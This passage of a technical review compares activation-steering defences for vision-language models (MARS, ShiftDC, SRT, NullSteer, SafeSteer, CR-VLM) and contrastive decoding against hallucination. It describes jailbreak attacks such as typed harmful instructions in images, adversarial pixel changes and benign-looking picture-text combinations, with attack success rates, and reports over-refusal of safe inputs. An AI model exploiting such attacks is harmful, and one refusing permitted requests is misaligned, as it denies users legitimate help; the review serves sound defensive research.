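| InternVL3.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.2 | 14.8 | 78.5 | 97.9 |
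| Qwen3.5 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 51.1 | 66.4 |

Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 need centering, because without it Molmo2 refuses nearly every picture and InternVL3.5 refuses most of the safe ones. In the two Qwen models, centering prevents some refusals of safe pictures but also many refusals of unsafe ones. The gap between the safe and unsafe refusal rates is wider without it, at 83 points instead of 76 in Qwen3-VL. For these models, centering acts more like a stricter refusal threshold than a way to uncover a hidden signal. Estimating the neutral mean from eight coloured images gave almost the same results as using 128. The largest loss was in Molmo2, whose refusal of unsafe pictures dropped from 68.1% to 63.7%.

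Steering at every layer instead of one left Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refusing fewer than 1% of the unsafe pictures and cut InternVL3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 36.5% to 18.0%. Removing the gate barely affected refusals but lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

With the complete method, accuracy on MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro changed by at most 0.1 points for four of the five models, but Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. This is a serious loss, about a quarter of the model's correct answers on MMMU, though D'Incà and colleagues describe it as modest over-refusal. It would have been hard to predict from the ViSU results, where the same model refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model refused the questions or answered them wrongly. The neutral mean from coloured images may be a worse reference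 point for exam questions with diagrams than for photographs. Anyone who wants to use MARS would need to test it on their own tasks.

### ShiftDC: a caption as the reference point

An earlier method also corrects for the effect of having an image in the input, but measures that effect by comparison with text. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) first replaced each image with a caption and compared the activations. For LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, they trained a linear classifier to recognise unsafe requests from the activations for text. When they applied it to requests with images, it correctly classed about 95% of the safe ones, but wrongly classed about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

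Images seem to move activations towards the safe side, and even a blank image had this effect. The cosine between this shift and the direction from unsafe to safe text was above 0.7 for harmful requests that succeeded as jailbreaks and below 0.2 for those that failed.

This seems to contradict the finding that pictures lie along the refusal direction, but both results can be true because they use different reference points. Suppose a harmful request with a caption has a refusal coordinate of 8, the same request with the picture has 5, and a harmless picture has 4. Both pictures lie along the refusal direction when measured from zero, even though replacing the caption with the harmful picture moves the request 3 units towards acceptance. D'Incà and colleagues also studied different, newer models, so some of the disagreement may be real.

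Zou and colleagues call their correction ShiftDC. Let s be the mean activation on safe text minus the mean on unsafe text, and let m = h_image − h_caption be the shift that the image causes. ShiftDC removes the part of this shift that lies along s:

h′ = h_image − [(m·s)/‖s‖²]·s

For example, take s = (1, 0), h_caption = (−2, 1) and h_image = (1, 3). Then m = h_image − h_caption = (3, 2), and subtracting its component along s, (3, 0), from h_image gives h′ = (−2, 3). This vector has the caption's position on the safety axis and the image's position on every other axis. The model can still use the details of the picture, but the caption determines how dangerous the request appears. This method requires the model to write and then read a caption for every input, whereas MARS computes its neutral mean only once.

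In LLaVA-1.5, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate on FigStep, which puts typed harmful instructions in an image, from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench images with both a picture and typed text, the rate fell from 70.5% to 43.6%. The mean fell from 53% to 10% in the eight categories for which Zou and colleagues print results. If all 13 categories count equally in the overall figure, the rate in the other five must have stayed at about 97%. These five include legal, financial and health advice, which models rarely refuse to give, and the measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. ShiftDC hardly affected utility, lowering the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 30.4.

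A caption is a poor reference point if it doesn't reveal the danger. For example, a user might ask how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation and attach a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man. Xiao, Cui and colleagues reran ShiftDC on such requests in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (September 2026). In Qwen3-VL, it lowered the attack success rate on FigStep from 28.6% to 22.8% but raised it on MM-SafetyBench from 43.1% to 47.7%. On a set where the picture and the text are each harmless on their own, the rate rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. ShiftDC also reduced Gemma 3's score on the MME benchmark by 30%.

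Xiao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the formula suggests how ShiftDC could make a model less safe. It removes the image's effect along s in both directions, so if a newer model recognises from the picture that a request is dangerous, ShiftDC removes that evidence too.

### Moving risky pictures towards the state that harmful words produce

Xiao and colleagues propose safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT). The method compares requests with openly harmful wording, which the model refuses, with risky combinations of pictures and harmless wording, which it answers. It subtracts the mean activation on the second set from the mean on the first to get a vector. Adding this vector should move the model's activations on a risky picture towards the state that normally leads to a refusal.

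A refusal vector's effect depends on the layer. In layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL, a refusal vector strongly raised the tendency to refuse harmless inputs. At layer 16, the SRT vector raised the tendency to refuse much more for risky inputs than for harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues think that the earlier layers represent an awareness of risk, which later layers turn into a refusal only if the rest of the input supports it. This roughly agrees with Fu and colleagues, who found that blocking layers 12 to 14 made attacks on Qwen2.5-VL more successful. SRT then adjusts the vector by gradient descent so that it disturbs harmless inputs less.

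In Qwen3-VL, SRT lowered the share of unsafe answers on SIUO, a set of harmless pictures and requests that are dangerous together, from 46.7% to 19.8%. It also lowered the attack success rate on FigStep from 28.6% to 8.2%. The plain difference between the means, which needs no gradient descent, achieved most of both reductions, reaching 25.1% on SIUO and 12.6% on FigStep. On the HoliSafe benchmark, harmful pictures with harmless text still succeeded 64.5% of the time after SRT, down from 92.5%.

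The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the steered model isn't simply refusing more. Its MM-Vet score went from 64.4 to 65.0, but this is weaker evidence that utility is intact because Xiao and colleagues used 217 MM-Vet questions as their harmless training examples. On a separate test of conversations about images, the score fell slightly from 95.1 to 94.0.

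SRT tests transfer from text less directly than MARS because it needs 300 risky examples with images. But it does show that the internal state produced by harmful words can also make a model refuse when the danger is in the image.

### Where the warning gets lost

When a model answers a dangerous request, it may have missed the danger in the picture, or it may have recognised the object without connecting it to safety. To distinguish these cases, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues built pairs of inputs that differ in one small detail (*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, 2026). In 60 pairs, only one region of the image changes, such as a traffic light that turns from green to red. In another 57, only one word of the request changes, such as "behind the railing" to "beyond the railing" at a cliff edge. They asked three models whether each combination of image and request was safe.

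The models classified an unsafe image as safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they correctly answered a direct question about the changed detail, so they had detected the hazard.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then copied activations from the safe input into the run on the unsafe one, layer by layer, and saw when the verdict changed. The information that decides the verdict is in the changed word or image region in early layers, in the text that follows in middle layers, and in the final token from a certain layer on. The move to the final token happens at almost the same layer for both kinds of pairs, for example 45 and 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

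At this point, one direction determines the verdict whether the evidence is a word or part of an image. The directions from the two kinds of pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.92, about as high as between two random halves of the same kind. Each also changes the verdicts on the other kind of pair. This is strong evidence for a shared safety direction, but the inputs that differ by a word also contain an image, so the effect of having an image cancels out in the subtraction. A direction from text alone doesn't have this advantage, which is why MARS needs centering.

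When the model misses a hazard in this experiment, activations in the edited image region change as much as they do when it judges correctly, but activations in the text after the image change only 9% to 20% as much. When the question is about the object itself rather than safety, the text activations change 75% to 85% as much, so information about the object can reach the text.

Steering the final token can amplify a weak signal but can't add one that hasn't reached that token. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that a fixed push towards "unsafe" recovered at most 18 of 59 hazards that the models had detected but misjudged. Strengthening the attention from the text to the most relevant visual tokens recovered 32. *Steering to Say No* (2026) also argues that images contribute too little to refusals, and that steering the language model is therefore ineffective when the decision should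 depend on the image. The ViSU results suggest that this claim is too pessimistic for pictures that are harmful in themselves. The claim is more plausible for cases like the gun and the railing, where the danger depends on both the picture and the request.

### Why ASTRA's text vectors did worse

Wang and colleagues concluded from their experiments with ASTRA that vectors from text are inadequate for defending vision-language models. MARS shows that this isn't true in general, but the two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

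The choice of models probably explains little. Both groups tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has weak safety training even for text. It refused only 33 of the 100 harmful prompts, so D'Incà and colleagues had to compute its refusal direction from those 33. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 32 points on HADES and by 28 on unsafe ViSU pictures.

A more likely explanation is how the methods apply the vectors. Wang and colleagues probably added their text vectors at a fixed strength and without centering. In MARS, omitting centering was enough to make Molmo2 refuse nearly every picture.

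The attacks also differ in a way that could matter for MARS. D'Incà and colleagues paired visibly harmful pictures with neutral requests, while Wang and colleagues paired adversarial images with openly harmful requests. MARS steers only if the centered activation already leans towards refusal. A successful pixel attack may well push it the other way, in which case MARS would not steer when the defence is needed. ASTRA instead steers when the activation leans towards the jailbreak. Good results on HADES therefore don't show how well MARS would work against adversarial images.

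ASTRA's results against a text-only attack, which adds strings of meaningless characters to the request, also suggest a shared mechanism. Its image vector lowered the attack success rate from 81.8% to 30.9% in Qwen2-VL and from 92.7% to 14.6% in LLaVA-1.5.

Comparing ASTRA's vector with text vectors in the same formula could settle most of the disagreement. The comparison should also include a refusal direction derived from safe and unsafe images, and test both kinds of gate on adversarial images, HADES and harmless pictures. If the text direction still did worse on adversarial images with the gate that suits those images, the attacks would be exploiting something the text direction doesn't capture.

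## NullSteer and other ways to leave harmless requests untouched

NullSteer, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds the product to the activation, without a gate like those of ASTRA and MARS. The matrix is built so that the product is zero for a collection of harmless inputs.

### What a null space is

Suppose we record the activations for some harmless inputs. The null space of this collection consists of all vectors at a right angle to every one of these activations. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and deletes the rest, so P·h = 0 for every harmless h in the collection. NullSteer then steers with

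h′ = h + λ·M·P·h

where λ is the steering strength and M is a second matrix that turns whatever P keeps into a push towards refusal. For the collected harmless inputs, the push is zero whatever M and λ are.

In two dimensions, let the harmless activations be (2, 0) and (5, 0). Both lie on the horizontal axis, so the null space is the vertical axis and P turns (x, y) into (0, y). A harmful activation at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). If the refusal vector is (4, 2), M must turn (0, 2) into (4, 2), and with λ = 1 the harmful activation moves to (7, 4). The harmless activation (5, 0) stays where it is because P turns it into (0, 0).

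Zhu and colleagues write that NullSteer steers only in directions orthogonal to harmless activations, but the formula doesn't require this. P limits which part of an activation causes a push, but it doesn't limit the direction of the push. In the example, the push is (4, 2), which is mostly along the harmless axis.

As *PatchBench* (2026) explains, the guarantee also covers only harmless inputs whose activations are weighted sums of the collected ones, or in other words lie in their span. A new harmless input at (4, 1) is outside the span and gets a push of (2, 1), half the full refusal vector. One at (4, 3) gets a push of (6, 3), which is stronger than the push the harmful input received.

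Adding (4, 1) to the collection would protect it, but no vector except zero is at a right angle to both (5, 0) and (4, 1). P would then be zero, and NullSteer would no longer steer harmful inputs either. The same happens in a model with 4,096 dimensions once the collection contains 4,096 independent activations. NullSteer therefore also treats directions in which the harmless activations vary very little as part of the null space. It can then still steer harmful inputs, but its push on the collected harmless inputs is close to zero rather than exactly zero.

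### Learning the push

To find M, Zhu and colleagues use 96 harmful examples and minimise

‖M·P·H − R‖² + a‖M·P‖² + b‖M·P·H − V‖²

The columns of H are the harmful activations, and R contains the refusal targets. The columns of V are activation differences like those ASTRA averages into its vector. The constants a and b weight the last two terms.

As printed, the last term makes the push more similar to V, which points towards the jailbreak, although Zhu and colleagues say that the term suppresses harmful directions. Yet in an ablation on MiniGPT-4 with unlimited perturbations, using this term without the refusal term lowered the attack success rate from 53.64% with no defence to 8.57%. Using the refusal term without the V term gave 8.36%, and using both gave 7.32%. Either the code uses the opposite sign, or a large enough push in either direction stops the attack.

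### Results on adversarial images

The tests follow ASTRA's design. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the smallest image changes and for unlimited ones. XSTest measures over-refusal using harmless questions that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on both XSTest and MM-Vet.

| Model | Defence | Changes up to 16 | No limit | MM-Vet | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | none | 44.55 | 53.64 | 19.40 | 87.6 |
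| MiniGPT-4 | ASTRA | 9.09 | 9.09 | 20.62 | 87.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | NullSteer | 7.62 | 7.32 | 21.05 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | none | 67.27 | 76.36 | 49.13 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | ASTRA | 6.06 | 15.45 | 48.66 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | NullSteer | 4.21 | 13.25 | 49.02 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 51.82 | 53.64 | 32.62 | 98.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ASTRA | 4.55 | 12.43 | 30.55 | 98.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | NullSteer | 3.18 | 10.25 | 31.20 | 98.8 |

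NullSteer is a strong defence in this test, but it is hardly better than ASTRA. Its lead, averaged over the four perturbation limits, is just under two percentage points on each model, or about two of the 110 requests. The paper's summary gives an average reduction of over 15% on MiniGPT-4, which matches the relative drop from ASTRA's 11.7% to NullSteer's 9.8%. Since the ASTRA scores probably come from the original paper, different test images or random sampling could account for a gap this small.

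The XSTest scores reduce the concern that ASTRA's gate would react to questions that merely sound dangerous, but they also show no clear advantage for the null space over the gate.

NullSteer and ASTRA have the same weaknesses. When Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer on Qwen2-VL with images that combined a harmful picture and typed text, 38.5% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 40.0% under ASTRA. For attackers who know the defence, they report results only on MiniGPT-4, where NullSteer lowered the success rate from 49.1% to 19.3% for pixel changes of up to 64. They don't report these results for Qwen2-VL, where ASTRA failed despite holding up well on MiniGPT-4. Results on the original benchmarks also overstate how well steering protects models, since *SteerProbe* (2026) raised the average harmful rate under three steering defences from 7.43% to 18.36%.

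### How much the null space contributes

Zhu and colleagues tested the terms used to fit M separately, but they report no test without P. The best evidence for the null space comes from *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which presented the text-only method they based NullSteer on. On Llama 3.1, adding a plain refusal vector to every input stopped all the jailbreaks in the test, but the model then answered only 4.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 92.4%. AlphaSteer stopped 91.9% of the jailbreaks, compared with 48.0% without steering, and the model still answered 91.2% of the harmless questions. AlphaSteer also replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the null space.

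In NullSteer, utility stopped improving at about eight harmless activations. Eight activations can block steering along at most eight of several thousand dimensions, so steering can still act on nearly all the ways a new harmless input might differ from them. If so few examples suffice, they probably remove mainly the large component that all activations share, as centering does. The rest of the protection for harmless inputs may come from M responding mostly to features that the harmful examples share.

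Tests of AlphaSteer by rival groups are less favourable. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), AlphaSteer offered a worse trade-off between steering and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, especially on Qwen 2.5. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaSteer kept 94.5% of the utility of 12 text-only models but helped little with models that already refused too many harmless questions. AlphaSteer is designed to leave harmless inputs untouched, so it also leaves mistaken refusals in place. All the steering methods they tested, including their own, gave uneven results on datasets they had not used to build the vectors.

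### SafeSteer: steering harmless requests the other way

*SafeSteer*, from September 2025, takes a different approach to harmless requests. It steers them away from refusal, which is meant to make the answers more informative. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the input with and without a safety prefix such as "As an AI assistant, …", and subtract the activations at one layer. This gives a raw vector for this particular input.
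2. Split the raw vector into a part inside a "safety subspace" and a remainder. Strengthen the first part, weaken the second and add them together again.
3. Use a small trained classifier to estimate the probability p that the request is harmful.
4. Steer the first tokens of the answer with a strength proportional to 2p − 1. If p is above 0.5, also begin the answer with the safety prefix.

The safety subspace consists of the few directions that account for most of the variation in the raw vectors for a set of harmful and harmless inputs. Five directions worked best. If the subspace were the horizontal axis, a raw vector of (3, 4) might become (4.5, 2), with the first coordinate multiplied by 1.5 and the second by 0.5.

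With p = 0.9, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.8, and with p = 0.1 it is −0.8, so a harmful request that the classifier mistakes for a harmless one is pushed towards compliance. NullSteer's worst case is milder here, because a harmful activation inside the harmless span isn't pushed at all. The classifier separated jailbreaks from MM-Vet questions almost perfectly, but ordinary questions about pictures are easy to tell from jailbreaks, so harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better test.

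The test set contained 40 harmful requests, each in eight forms, including plain text with a blank image, typed text in an image and adversarial images. The average attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-1.5, from about 25% to 1.8% on MiniGPT-4 and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. The paper's introduction gives 5.9% as the result for three models, but this is the LLaVA-1.5 figure. MM-Vet scores rose by 1.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 and hardly changed on the other two.

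An ablation on LLaVA-1.5 adds the components one at a time:

| Components | Successful attacks, of 320 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| none | 201 | 28.1 |
| safety prefix on every answer | 68 | 9.2 |
| + classifier | 68 | 27.8 |
| + raw steering vector | 43 | 28.0 |
| + safety subspace | 35 | 29.7 |
| + variable strength | 19 | 29.8 |

The prefix provides most of the protection, stopping 133 attacks before any steering. The classifier then restores nearly all the lost utility by limiting the prefix to suspicious requests. Steering stops another 49 attacks, but only eight of these depend on the safety subspace, the paper's main idea. The 5.9% is therefore the combined result of the prompt prefix, the classifier and the steering vector. On harmless MM-Vet questions, the complete method took 2.05 seconds per answer instead of 1.71.

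### Letting the operator choose what to refuse

NullSteer and SafeSteer rely on a fixed set of examples to define what is harmful, but operators may want different rules. Questions about trading bitcoin, for example, may be acceptable in one country and not in another. *Steering to Say No* (February 2026) describes CR-VLM, which trains a small network to steer a model according to the rules the operator chooses.

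The training data consist of 200 questions that the model should answer and 200 that it should refuse. CR-VLM appends "Sorry," to the forbidden questions and measures how this changes the activations, to get a refusal vector even from models with little safety training. The network learns to reproduce this change for forbidden questions and to leave the activations unchanged for allowed ones. Another term in the training objective keeps the average changes for the two groups at right angles.

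In the tests, the allowed questions came from one school or university subject, such as biology or art theory, and the forbidden ones from others. Across four models and six choices of subject, human raters found that the steered models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of the forbidden questions. They refused at most 0.5% of the allowed questions in ScienceQA, but up to 10.5% in the harder MMMU. Surprisingly, LLaVA-1.5 refused 80.5% to 100% of the allowed questions without the right-angle term, even though the rest of the objective already penalises any change to those questions' activations.

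These results show that steering can tell topics apart, which is easier than recognising a disguised harmful request. An operator also needs new examples and a new training run each time the rules change.

### Side effects on seeing

A steered model that stops answering questions about images may have lost the visual information it needs, or it may still have that information but decline to answer. In a related study, *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models harmless questions about pictures and told them to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. This instruction raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate from zero to 32% on VQAv2, a general test, and from zero to 56% on POPE.

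The image still influenced the models when they abstained. Gupta and Chakraborty compared the score of the first word of each response with the original image and with a corrupted one, and the scores differed for abstentions too. But the first word of an abstention is part of the refusal, so this shows that the image affects whether the model abstains, not that the model has the information needed to answer.

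Removing the refusal direction, which was computed from abstentions and answers, is a better test. On VQAv2, subtracting it from Qwen3-VL's activations reduced abstentions from 32% to 9% and raised correct answers from 63% to 81%, so the model could correctly answer many of the questions it had declined. On POPE, abstentions almost disappeared, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. POPE questions have only two possible answers, so the model did no better than guessing on those it had declined, and abstaining was probably justified.

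Adding the direction shows what a defence could do to harmless questions if it steered them by mistake. In Qwen3-VL, correct answers on VQAv2 fell from 63% to 51% while wrong answers hardly changed, so the drop came almost entirely from abstentions. In Phi-3-Vision, correct answers fell from 34% to 20% and wrong answers rose from 22% to 30%. The direction comes from caution about uncertain answers, so a direction derived from harmful requests may behave differently.

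## Steering compared with contrastive decoding

Most papers on steering against hallucination compare their method with Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) and OPERA. Both change how the model chooses each word from its predictions, without changing its activations. Steering usually does better, but some of its lead comes from weak baselines. VCD's actual gains are smaller than its published ones, and several steering papers compute their unsteered scores from sampled answers, which lowers accuracy on yes/no questions.

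### How VCD and OPERA choose words

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, argue that a model falls back on word habits when it can't see an image clearly. They added more and more noise to a photograph of a black banana. "Black" became less probable as its colour, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". VCD therefore makes the model predict each word twice, once with the real image v and once with a noised copy v′, and subtracts the second prediction:

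score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | v) − α · logit(y | v′)

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Leng and colleagues set α to 1.

Suppose a picture shows a plate without a fork, and the user asks whether there is a fork:

| | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Noised image | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
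| VCD | 2 · 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 | 2 · 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 27% |

With the noised image, the model relies on its learned association between plates and forks, so it is even more likely to answer "yes". Subtracting this prediction from the one for the original image changes the wrong "yes" to a correct "no".

The subtraction can also promote nonsense. As Huang points out, a word can score high just because its probability in the second prediction is tiny, even if it is implausible in the first. VCD therefore uses a plausibility constraint that keeps only words at least β times as probable as the most probable word, given the real image. With the usual β of 0.1 and only two possible answers, the constraint removes the less probable answer once the other exceeds about 91%. In the example, "no" starts at 38%, so both answers stay available.

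VCD needs no training, but it needs a second forward pass through the model for every word.

OPERA (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce hallucination without using a damaged image. In long captions, tokens with little content, such as full stops, sometimes attract strong attention from all the tokens after them, and invented objects often appear within ten tokens of such a point. Huang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the model then relies on a summary of its own text instead of on the visual tokens. OPERA runs beam search with five candidate texts and lowers the scores of candidates that show this attention pattern. If the pattern persists, OPERA returns to the token where it began and chooses a different continuation. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 44.6% with OPERA, 48.8% with ordinary beam search and 45.0% with greedy decoding, so OPERA barely improved on greedy decoding, the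 simplest method. In another model, Shikra, it lowered CHAIR_S from 50.4% with beam search to 36.2%. Huang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on POPE were marginal, because its short answers leave little room for the pattern to develop.

### VCD makes models say "yes" more often

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, April 2025) re-examined VCD and similar methods. It compared VCD with a deliberately crude rule that answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The rule uses no additional information about the image. The table gives POPE accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on MSCOCO photographs, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets, all in per cent.

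| Setting | No intervention | VCD | Close calls become "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 (39.2) | 88.6 (46.4) | 89.6 (44.2) |
| Popular | 85.8 (40.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 87.3 (46.5) |
| Adversarial | 83.6 (42.6) | 81.9 (53.1) | 83.6 (50.1) |
| Average | 85.5 (40.7) | 85.6 (49.4) | 86.8 (46.9) |

VCD leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, and the crude rule does better in every setting. Half of the questions name an object that is present, but the unsteered model answers "yes" to fewer than half. More "yes" answers therefore help until the model gives too many of them for absent objects, as happens with VCD in the adversarial setting.

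Accuracy and the share of "yes" answers together determine how often the model affirms present and absent objects. In the random setting, the model affirms 85% of present objects with VCD, up from 76%, and 8% of absent ones, up from 2%. In the adversarial setting, the rate for absent objects rises from 9% to 21%. On this test, VCD therefore increases the errors it was designed to prevent. Leng and colleagues had already reported nearly the same result in an appendix. With greedy decoding in the random setting, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.5%, while precision fell from 97.3% to 91.8%.

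The cause is that noise makes the model miss real objects rather than invent absent ones. When Yin, Si and Wang gave the model only the noised images in the random setting, it said "yes" to 28.2% of the questions. Its accuracy of 76.7% implies that it said "yes" to only about 1.5% of the questions about absent objects, fewer than with clear images.

In the fork example, suppose the real image gives "yes" and "no" logits of 2.0 and 2.5, and the noised image gives 0.5 and 2.0. VCD's scores are then 3.5 and 3.0, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". This corrects the answer if there is a fork, but otherwise introduces a hallucination.

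On two other POPE datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, the unsteered model's answers were more evenly split between yes and no, and VCD lowered accuracy in all six settings, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. Yin, Si and Wang conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination. The evidence for this is strong for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. On Qwen-VL, VCD improved accuracy in all three MSCOCO settings, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, but the crude rule again improved it more.

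### How the constraint helps a model that samples

Most of VCD's published gains come from experiments with sampling. In the random setting on MSCOCO, Leng and colleagues report that VCD raises LLaVA-1.5's score from 83.3% to 87.7%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 1.4 points in their test with greedy decoding.

Sampling is a poor way to answer yes/no questions. In an example from Yin, Si and Wang, the model correctly gives "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone, but with sampling it still answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. The model then always answers "no", and the contrast with a noised image contributes nothing to this improvement.

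To measure this effect, they applied the constraint to ordinary sampling without any contrast. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and setting, was 80.2% with plain sampling, 81.8% with the constraint alone and 82.0% with full VCD. The constraint thus accounts for nearly nine tenths of the average gain. Its share was about 60% on MSCOCO, while on A-OKVQA the constraint alone did better than VCD. Greedy decoding without any intervention reached 84.8%, because it always picks the most probable answer, whereas the constraint removes only very improbable ones.

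Leng and colleagues' own tests on the four hallucination-related parts of MME suggest the same thing. Plain sampling scored 565 points, and VCD without the constraint scored 577, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a stricter constraint (β = 0.5), VCD scored 635.

### Other forms of contrastive decoding

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, confirm that the constraint and a shift towards "yes" can inflate scores, but they also find that AvisC doesn't share VCD's weakness. AvisC makes its comparison by changing the visual tokens inside the model instead of adding noise to the picture. In their POPE test, AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model affirmed from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it affirmed from 8.1% to 7.0%, while VCD raised both shares.

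They then built a multiple-choice test from 2,000 photographs, with answer options that mixed objects in the picture with absent ones. For each question, they checked whether the subtraction increased the real objects' lead in logits over the absent ones. On questions with one right answer, VCD increased it only 41.6% of the time and lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC increased it 98.3% of the time and raised accuracy to 83.1%. Tripling α lowered accuracy with VCD to 63.3% and raised it with AvisC to 87.2%.

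This is good evidence against treating all contrastive decoding as equivalent to VCD. But the accuracies again come from sampling, so some of AvisC's gain could come from raising the probability of the option the model already ranks first. Suppose the altered visual tokens gave all five options the same logit. With α = 1, the subtraction would double every difference between the options' logits. Sampling would then pick the top option more often, even though the ranking hadn't changed. Greedy decoding would show how many wrong answers AvisC corrects.

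### What this means for published steering results

VTI, which adds one vector to the image encoder and another to the language model, appears to beat VCD easily on POPE, but the baseline in that comparison is low. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 of 79.8% without steering, 82.3% with VCD, 84.2% with OPERA and 86.5% with VTI. The same model reached 85.5% on MSCOCO with greedy decoding and no intervention.

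The low baseline probably comes from sampling, although Liu and colleagues name beam search as the default decoding method. Their unsteered accuracy in the random setting, 83.49%, is the average of the three sampling results that Leng and colleagues published for MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. The popular and adversarial scores and all three VCD scores also match to two decimals. These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the size that Yin, Si and Wang also tested.

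Two other steering methods seem to have the same baseline. ICT, which steers selected attention heads, has an unsteered accuracy of 79.0% on GQA. DMAS, which retrieves a vector based on the question, scores 81.4% on MSCOCO and 565 points on MME without steering. All three figures equal Leng and colleagues' sampling results. The next table compares the published POPE accuracies, in per cent, with the greedy baseline from Yin, Si and Wang.

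| Method | Photographs | Unsteered, as published | Steered | Unsteered, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | MSCOCO or all three datasets | 79.8 | 86.5 | 85.5 or 84.8 |
| ICT | GQA | 79.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| DMAS | MSCOCO | 81.4 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| DMAS | GQA | 78.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |

Against the greedy baseline, gains of 5 to 7 points shrink to between 0.5 and 1.7. VTI has two possible baselines because Liu and colleagues describe the test inconsistently. They mention 27,000 questions, the total for all three datasets, but say the questions come from MSCOCO. Their appendix lists 3,000 per setting, which also fits a single dataset. If they used MSCOCO alone, the crude rule's average of 86.8% is slightly better than VTI's. If they used all three datasets, VTI is ahead, since the rule averages only 83.6%.

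VTI's apparent reduction in hallucination could come entirely from a change in decoding. In the random setting, VTI halves the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 says absent objects are present, from about 10% in the published baseline to 5%. With greedy decoding, the unsteered model already has a rate of about 5% across the three datasets, and 2% on MSCOCO.

This comparison combines results from different papers, so it isn't a controlled test. The papers may differ in their prompts and in how they read the answers, and such details can change scores by more than the gains being compared. In the next study, for example, the same LLaVA-1.5 scored only 76.6% on GQA with greedy decoding, eight points below the figure in the table.

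### Activation Steering Decoding

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, combine the two approaches. Their method, ASD, contrasts two predictions for the same undamaged image, one steered away from hallucination and one steered towards it:

1. The model describes 1,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail.
2. If a sentence mentions an absent object, label all its tokens as hallucinated.
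3. At each layer, subtract the mean activation of the hallucinated tokens from that of the others to get a steering vector v. (The printed formula has the labels reversed.)
4. For a new input, run the model once with λ₊v added at every layer and once with λ₋v subtracted.
5. Combine the two predictions with VCD's formula, using the first in place of the real image's prediction and the second in place of the noised one's.

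The contrast magnifies the effect of steering. Suppose each unit of steering changes a word's logit l by g. The two predictions are then l + λ₊g and l − λ₋g, and their combination is

(1 + α)(l + λ₊g) − α(l − λ₋g) = l + [(1 + α)λ₊ + αλ₋] · g

The best strengths in the experiments were λ₊ = 0.2 and λ₋ = 0.4. With these values and an illustrative α = 1, the bracket is 0.8. The output shifts as if the steering strength were 0.8, but neither run is steered at more than 0.4. Real models follow this calculation less closely, especially under strong steering, which is a reason to keep the strength in each run small.

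The labels are coarse because one invented object marks its whole sentence as hallucinated. Invented objects also tend to come late in a caption, so v may partly represent the difference between early and late sentences. Su and colleagues show that a simple classifier recognises hallucinated tokens with 82.5% accuracy, but they drew the training and test tokens from the same 500 images. The classifier may have benefited from training on other tokens from the same sentences.

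These are the POPE accuracies for LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

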